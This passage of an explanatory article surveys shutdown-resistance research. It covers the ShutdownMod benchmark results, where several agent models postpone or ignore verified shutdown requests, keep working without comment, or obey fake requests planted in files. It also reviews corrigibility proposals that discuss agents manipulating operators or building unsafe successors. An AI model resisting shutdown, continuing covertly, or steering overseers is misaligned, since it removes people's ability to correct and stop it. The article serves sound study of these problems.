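In October 2026, Thornley and five co-authors released *ShutdownMod*, a method for testing how models respond to shutdown requests across many tasks. The researchers take a record of an agent partway through a job, insert a shutdown request, and see what a model does next. An agent might reasonably ignore a request that could be a trick, so they let the model check a digital signature showing whether the request came from its trusted operator. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for the check and then decide.

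The researchers tested seven models on 50 jobs from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (records of real developers working with coding agents). They inserted each of six kinds of request, from a plain order to stop to a warning that the token budget was nearly used up, at ten points in every job, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply most often on the command-line tasks, in 3.6% of tests, compared with 1.4% for the developer records and 0.8% for the software repairs.

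The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check. In a separate test, they hid 32 fake shutdown requests per model in files and query results that the model read as it worked, and the right response was to carry on.

| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, no check | Fake requests obeyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
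| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 11.0% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The percentages show how often models failed to comply with the researchers' own requests. They mostly support Rajamanoharan and Nanda's view that clarity matters. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of unsigned requests on Terminal-Bench but none of those it could check. It also obeyed only one fake request, so much of the apparent resistance in the unsigned tests may be sensible caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with most unsigned requests but also with most fake ones.

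Clarity did not remove the effect entirely. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and found the request genuine. In one case on SWE-bench, Kimi verified a request and then postponed the shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". Across the three collections, models put the task ahead of the request in 12% to 26% of non-compliant responses. In others they gave no reason, and in most of those on the two benchmarks they kept working, so an operator who watched only for open refusals would have missed these cases.

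Some recorded failures are less serious than they sound. In about 18% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing. The failure rates also depend heavily on the wording. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain orders to stop, compared with 6.1% overall.

Models may behave better when they recognise a test. The researchers asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The estimates averaged above 0.9 for both benchmarks but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 that the same two models gave to transcripts from real use. The low rate of non-compliance on SWE-chat is therefore harder to attribute to models recognising a test.

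None of the jobs could have led to a catastrophe, so the results leave Thorstad's narrower question open. The models' goals also came from the prompt, whereas Thornley worries most about goals that an agent picks up by accident in training. *ShutdownMod* begins when the request arrives, so an agent that had talked its operator out of ever sending one would get a perfect score.

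## How earlier alignment researchers responded

John Wentworth, one of the contest's judges, began working on the philosophers' ideas in 2023. After discussions with Sami Petersen, he wrote *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, about an agent that should pursue an on-goal until somebody presses the shutdown button and an off-goal after that. As Soares and colleagues had found, simple ways of combining these goals give the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed.

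Wentworth argued, much as Thornley had with his Second Theorem, that no complete set of preferences fits the behaviour people want. The library agent should work to catalogue 100 books instead of 90, but it should not work to exchange either result for shutdown, or shutdown for either result.

He also suspected that a single-number reward could not produce such preferences. DReST uses a single number, and gridworld agents trained with it choose at random in a pattern that fits a preferential gap. But this pattern is not a gap in Wentworth's stricter sense, and the language models trained with DReST often gave something up to influence their shutdown.

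A commenter on the post questioned Thornley's assumption that resisting shutdown uses resources the agent wants for its goal. A computer may have no better use for its spare capacity than taking over its shutdown button. Making up data for the overseers can take less effort than gathering it. If the button needs maintenance, the agent saves effort by letting it break. Neutrality gives no protection in such cases. Soares and colleagues had the last case in mind when they asked for agents that repair their safety measures.

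Wentworth thought the solution might depend on causality. He wanted an agent that would neither cause nor prevent shutdown, even if its deals left the overall odds of shutdown the same.

### Two subagents with vetoes

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024), Wentworth and David Lorell turned this idea into a design. They thanked Thornley and Petersen for proposals that contributed to it. In the comments, one of the co-authors said that Thornley's proposal had got him thinking about subagents, though he had never understood it well enough to say how the two designs were related.

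The AI contains two subagents, each of which maximises expected utility. In the library, one cares about books and the other about shutting down properly. Both must agree on every action, or the AI takes a default action such as doing nothing. They can also make binding contracts with each other. What they maximise is

$$E[U_N \mid do(\text{not pressed})] \quad\text{and}\quad E[U_S \mid do(\text{pressed})]$$

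The notation $do(\cdot)$, which comes from the study of causation, means that something outside the situation sets the button's state, so nothing in the world can affect it. Whatever else happens, the book subagent therefore plans as if the button will stay unpressed, and the shutdown subagent plans as if it will be pressed.

Each is happy to promise the other full control of the AI in a case that it treats as impossible. So they agree that the book subagent will take over if nobody presses the button at noon, and the shutdown subagent will take over if somebody does. The AI then does what people want in the afternoon. The vetoes matter in the morning, and they deal with the problems from 2015 as follows:

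- **Disconnecting the button.** The book subagent expects no press, so disconnecting the button would lose 10 books for nothing.
- **Building a cart without a stop switch.** This would save time worth one book. But the shutdown subagent expects a press, and a cart that keeps rolling afterwards, so it vetoes the plan if that is worse than the default.
- **Managing the news.** Armstrong's agent would build an arm that presses its button if a coin lands tails. The book subagent treats the button as unconnected to the arm, so it gains nothing by building one.

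A commenter thought that the subagents would still manage the news, and calculated the averages for a lottery that could give the AI control of its button. One of the proposers replied that the commenter had used ordinary conditional probabilities instead of $do(\cdot)$, and the commenter accepted this.

Wentworth and Lorell proposed one subagent for each time at which people might press the shutdown button, and another for the case where they never press it.

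### What critics made of the subagents

Tom Everitt pointed out in the comments that the design was closely related to causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor had proposed in 2016, and that he and Ryan Carey had formalised similar ideas. Taylor commented that the AI would bet heavily that the state of the button has nothing to do with people pressing it, and could lose money to anyone who knew better. One of the proposers thought this might be acceptable, since a corrigible agent would probably be inefficient in some ways. He suggested adding a subagent with accurate beliefs that only tries to make money on the AI's internal bets, but did not know whether the subagent would bring back the incentive to influence the button.

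Snyder's theorem shows that some loss of this kind is hard to avoid. Even with a 90% chance of shutdown at noon, the book subagent wants to spend the morning sorting crates, and the shutdown subagent doesn't care about books. The AI therefore makes a poor bet about its own shutdown, as a neutral+ agent can. It could lose more than a neutral+ agent, which at least counts what it achieves before an early shutdown.

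Another commenter, apparently Thornley, objected that each subagent has to be badly mistaken about the chance of shutdown. It might be hard to keep them so mistaken, and the mistake might spread to their other beliefs. One of the proposers agreed.

The other difficulty was about investment. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 at every timestep, and investing is worth −1 at first and 10 at every later timestep. The shutdown subagent is sure that shutdown comes before the investment pays off, so it vetoes the investment. The reply was that the subagents have different utility functions, and the shutdown subagent may not count those gains and losses at all. That seems right, but it makes the choice of $U_S$ important. If the default is to do nothing and this already suits the shutdown subagent perfectly, the subagent will veto everything else. Wentworth and Lorell listed this among their unsolved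 problems.

They also acknowledged that the AI would not look after its button or its operators. Neither subagent thinks that removing the button would change whether a press happens, so neither has a reason to object. A commenter instead expected the subagents to lock the button in a vault, because what it shows matters a lot to both and people might interfere with a correct reading.

Extending the design beyond shutdown could be impractical. If people can give ten yes-or-no instructions, there are 1,024 possible combinations, each with its own subagent. If each subagent independently has a 1% chance of vetoing a plan, the chance that none of them vetoes it is about 1 in 30,000. The commenter who raised the general problem still thought the design could plausibly solve the shutdown problem.

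The discussion on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* also reopened the argument about Holtman's 2019 design when a reader asked whether Wentworth and Lorell knew of it. One of them, who had not seen it, spent about an hour on it and concluded that it "basically doesn't work" because the agent would build successors that resist shutdown. He suspected a mistake in one of Holtman's proofs but had not found it. The reader replied that Holtman's simulation showed the opposite and offered to program any counterexample he could describe. A suspected error is weak evidence against a proof and a simulation, though Holtman's assumption that the agent can observe everything is a real limitation.

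### Max Harms and corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, argued for a different target, "corrigibility as singular target", in a series of posts published in June 2024, beginning with *0. CAST*. The agent's only goal would be to keep certain people, its principals, in a position to guide and correct it. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) applies the idea to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI systems.

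Harms objects to combining corrigibility with another goal. An agent that wants both to catalogue books and to be corrigible has a reason to get around its corrigibility whenever it interferes with the cataloguing. He would instead have the librarians train an agent to be obedient, and then tell it to catalogue books. He considers obedience much simpler than human values. He also hoped that if training slightly missed the target, the agent would still be corrigible enough to help people fix it.

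#### Whether preferences need gaps

Harms reviewed Thornley's and Wentworth's work in the series and doubted that a shutdown button calls for incomplete preferences. The apparent need for them disappears, he argued, if the agent also cares about whether it has spent any effort. Applied to the library, his point is that a complete ranking can produce the behaviour Wentworth described. For example, from best to worst:

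1. shutdown, with no effort spent
2. 100 books, with no effort spent
3. 100 books, with effort spent
4. 90 books, with no effort spent
5. 90 books, with effort spent
6. shutdown, with effort spent

An agent with this ranking will try to get 100 books instead of 90, but it will not try to avoid shutdown or bring it about.

Harms admitted that such a ranking quickly fails when the options change or the agent faces gambles. It also has a flaw within the example. Any ranking that produces this behaviour must place effortless shutdown above 100 books with effort, and 100 books with effort above 90 books without effort. So if the agent can choose between shutdown and 90 books, both without effort, it will choose shutdown. This is a small instance of Thornley's Second Theorem.

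Thornley replied that one can always make an agent's preferences complete by describing the outcomes in more detail. But he was asking what developers can train an agent to do, and more complicated preferences may be harder to train. He also argued that adding detail in this way would make coherence arguments trivial, because it can make even circular trades look consistent. Harms thanked him and conceded several technical points about the axioms.

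#### Successors and bystanders

Thornley and Harms disagreed more about safety in practice. Thornley expects a neutral agent to build neutral helpers, because copying itself is the easiest way to make one. Harms imagined an agent that needs 99,000 keystrokes to create a neutral helper and only 55,000 to create an ordinary maximiser on an unsecured server. It chooses the maximiser to save effort, and by the time anyone notices, pressing the first agent's shutdown button no longer helps. Thornley answered that the agent would not spend effort hiding what it had done, and that people could train it to build only corrigible helpers. Harms asked why that would be easier than training the agent itself to be corrigible.

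Harms also thought an agent could cause a catastrophe without resisting shutdown. It might burn forests for fuel, or manipulate people because they are useful for making paperclips. Thornley suggested combining POST with Harms's kind of corrigibility. POST leaves open what an agent prefers among trajectories of the same length, so developers could use those preferences to instil corrigibility as a second line of defence.

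Harms was also unpersuaded by Wentworth and Lorell's subagent proposal. If one subagent wants paperclips and the other wants the AI suspended to disk, they could agree to build a successor that suspends the AI and then fills the universe with paperclips. This deal works only if the shutdown subagent doesn't care what successors do. But Wentworth and Lorell had simply assumed a suitable shutdown goal, as Soares and colleagues had in 2015.

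#### The mistake in Harms's formula

In 2025, Harms withdrew part of his own proposal. He had tried to define corrigibility mathematically, by having the AI maximise people's power to get what they want. If the AI can bring about any result it likes, and people's actions fully reveal some set of values, the quantity it maximises is

$$E[v(f(v',v))]-E[v(f(v',v'))]$$

Here $v$ and $v'$ are two sets of values, drawn independently at random. The term $f(a,b)$ is the result the AI brings about for a person who has values $a$ but acts like someone with values $b$, and $v(\cdot)$ is how good that result is according to $v$. Harms subtracted the second term to set a baseline for having no power.

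Suppose people are equally likely to want tea or coffee, and the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. An obedient AI serves whatever a person's actions ask for. Its first term is 1 and its second is 0.5, so it scores 0.5. Another AI is obedient when people's actions don't match their values, but causes a disaster worth −100 when they do. Its first term is −49.5 and its second is −100, so it scores 50.5. The second AI scores far higher under the formula, and in real life people's actions usually do match their values.

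Harms discarded the formula and advised readers not to trust his mathematics. Conversations with Wentworth and others had also made him less confident that developers could start with a nearly corrigible agent and improve it step by step. He worried that fixing a small flaw in behaviour might require building a very different kind of mind, and that repeated corrections might remove the warning signs without removing the problem. He still thinks corrigibility is the best target for anyone who builds such an AI, but would prefer that nobody build one yet.

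In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Harms said that effectively nobody was working on corrigibility full time. If corrigibility includes shutdown, his claim is hard to reconcile with the DReST experiments, which had been under way for more than a year. However, those experiments do not test the broader kind of corrigibility he wants.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the researchers who posed the shutdown problem, returned to it in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe workshops where mathematicians looked for a solution. The participants included a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but nobody had a really good idea. Yudkowsky and Soares do not mention the contest, Thornley or incomplete preferences,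 although Soares had judged the contest and praised Thornley's entry.

The earlier researchers now regret presenting the problem as a choice between normal operation and shutdown, and wish they had called it something like the "preference-learning problem". They meant the shutdown button to represent a single piece of information about what people want. They were looking for an AI that would let such information change its goals, without removing the mechanism for changing them or manipulating people into giving answers that are easy to satisfy. They also didn't want the AI to predict what it would eventually learn and then ignore people who say the process has gone wrong.

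On this description, the neutral agent Thornley offers as a backup is only a partial answer. It lets people shut it down and retrain it, but it does not aim to learn from them.

*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a 2025 forum post, reproduces this material along with an argument that corrigibility is "anti-natural". On this argument, solving hard problems means finding unexpected ways around obstacles, and an agent that can do that can also find ways around its programmers' restrictions. Commenters on Thornley's work had made a similar point about agents that treat people as obstacles.

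In the discussion of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a commenter who appears to be Thornley objected that MIRI's failure to find a solution did not justify great confidence that the problem is hard. The 2015 paper covers only agents that maximise expected utility, and he thought the arguments for considering only those agents were weak. Someone replied that building a useful agent of another kind was probably harder than finding a clever trick for maximisers. The original commenter considered this a reasonable first guess, but thought the results since 2015 suggested that no such trick exists.

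One respondent defended expected utility theory as the best available account of rational agents, and compared rejecting it to rejecting Newton's theory of gravity for having gaps. Another replied that the theory ignores the resources that thinking uses, and that this may be why evolution has not produced animals that fit it.

### Putting the instruction first

Researchers outside the alignment forums have also responded to Thornley's theorems. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove a version of his results and propose a different solution. They write that Thornley offered no definitive solution, which is true of his paper on the theorems, but he had published his proposal for incomplete preferences separately.

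Benavoli and colleagues also use incomplete preferences, but the preferences are the human's. Their robot tries to learn what a person wants, as in the off-switch game. Developers often train language models by having people choose the better of two answers. Someone who cannot compare the answers may choose one today and the other tomorrow. A robot learning from these choices would underestimate how rational the person is, and so have less reason to defer to them. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want to let people say that they cannot choose.

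One approach to shutdown starts by assuming that a person's wishes about shutdown are independent of their wishes about the task. The robot can then assign a value to each and add them up. But if shutting down always has the same value, the robot favours or disfavours it whatever the person says, so that value has to depend on the person's instruction.

The value of obeying also has to be large enough. If obeying an order to shut down is worth as much as cataloguing 100 books, a robot that could catalogue 101 by disobeying will disobey. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that obedience must be worth infinitely more than the task. Such utilities are called non-Archimedean, because no amount of the lesser good adds up to the greater. The robot first compares its options by whether they obey the instruction, and considers the books only to break ties. Benavoli and colleagues suggest that a model's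 system prompt, the standing instructions that usually come from its developer, could have the same strict priority over users' requests.

Giving obedience infinite priority over other goals causes problems under uncertainty. A robot that can always make obedience slightly more likely by checking its shutdown mechanism again will never catalogue a book. Harms worried similarly that an AI asked to save a child from a burning building might do nothing, because acting could disturb its off switch.

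A robot that puts obedience strictly first but otherwise wants books can also influence which instruction it gets, for example by reassuring the librarians so that they never order a shutdown. A robot that cared only about what the librarians want would have less reason to do this, but it would first have to correctly learn what they want.
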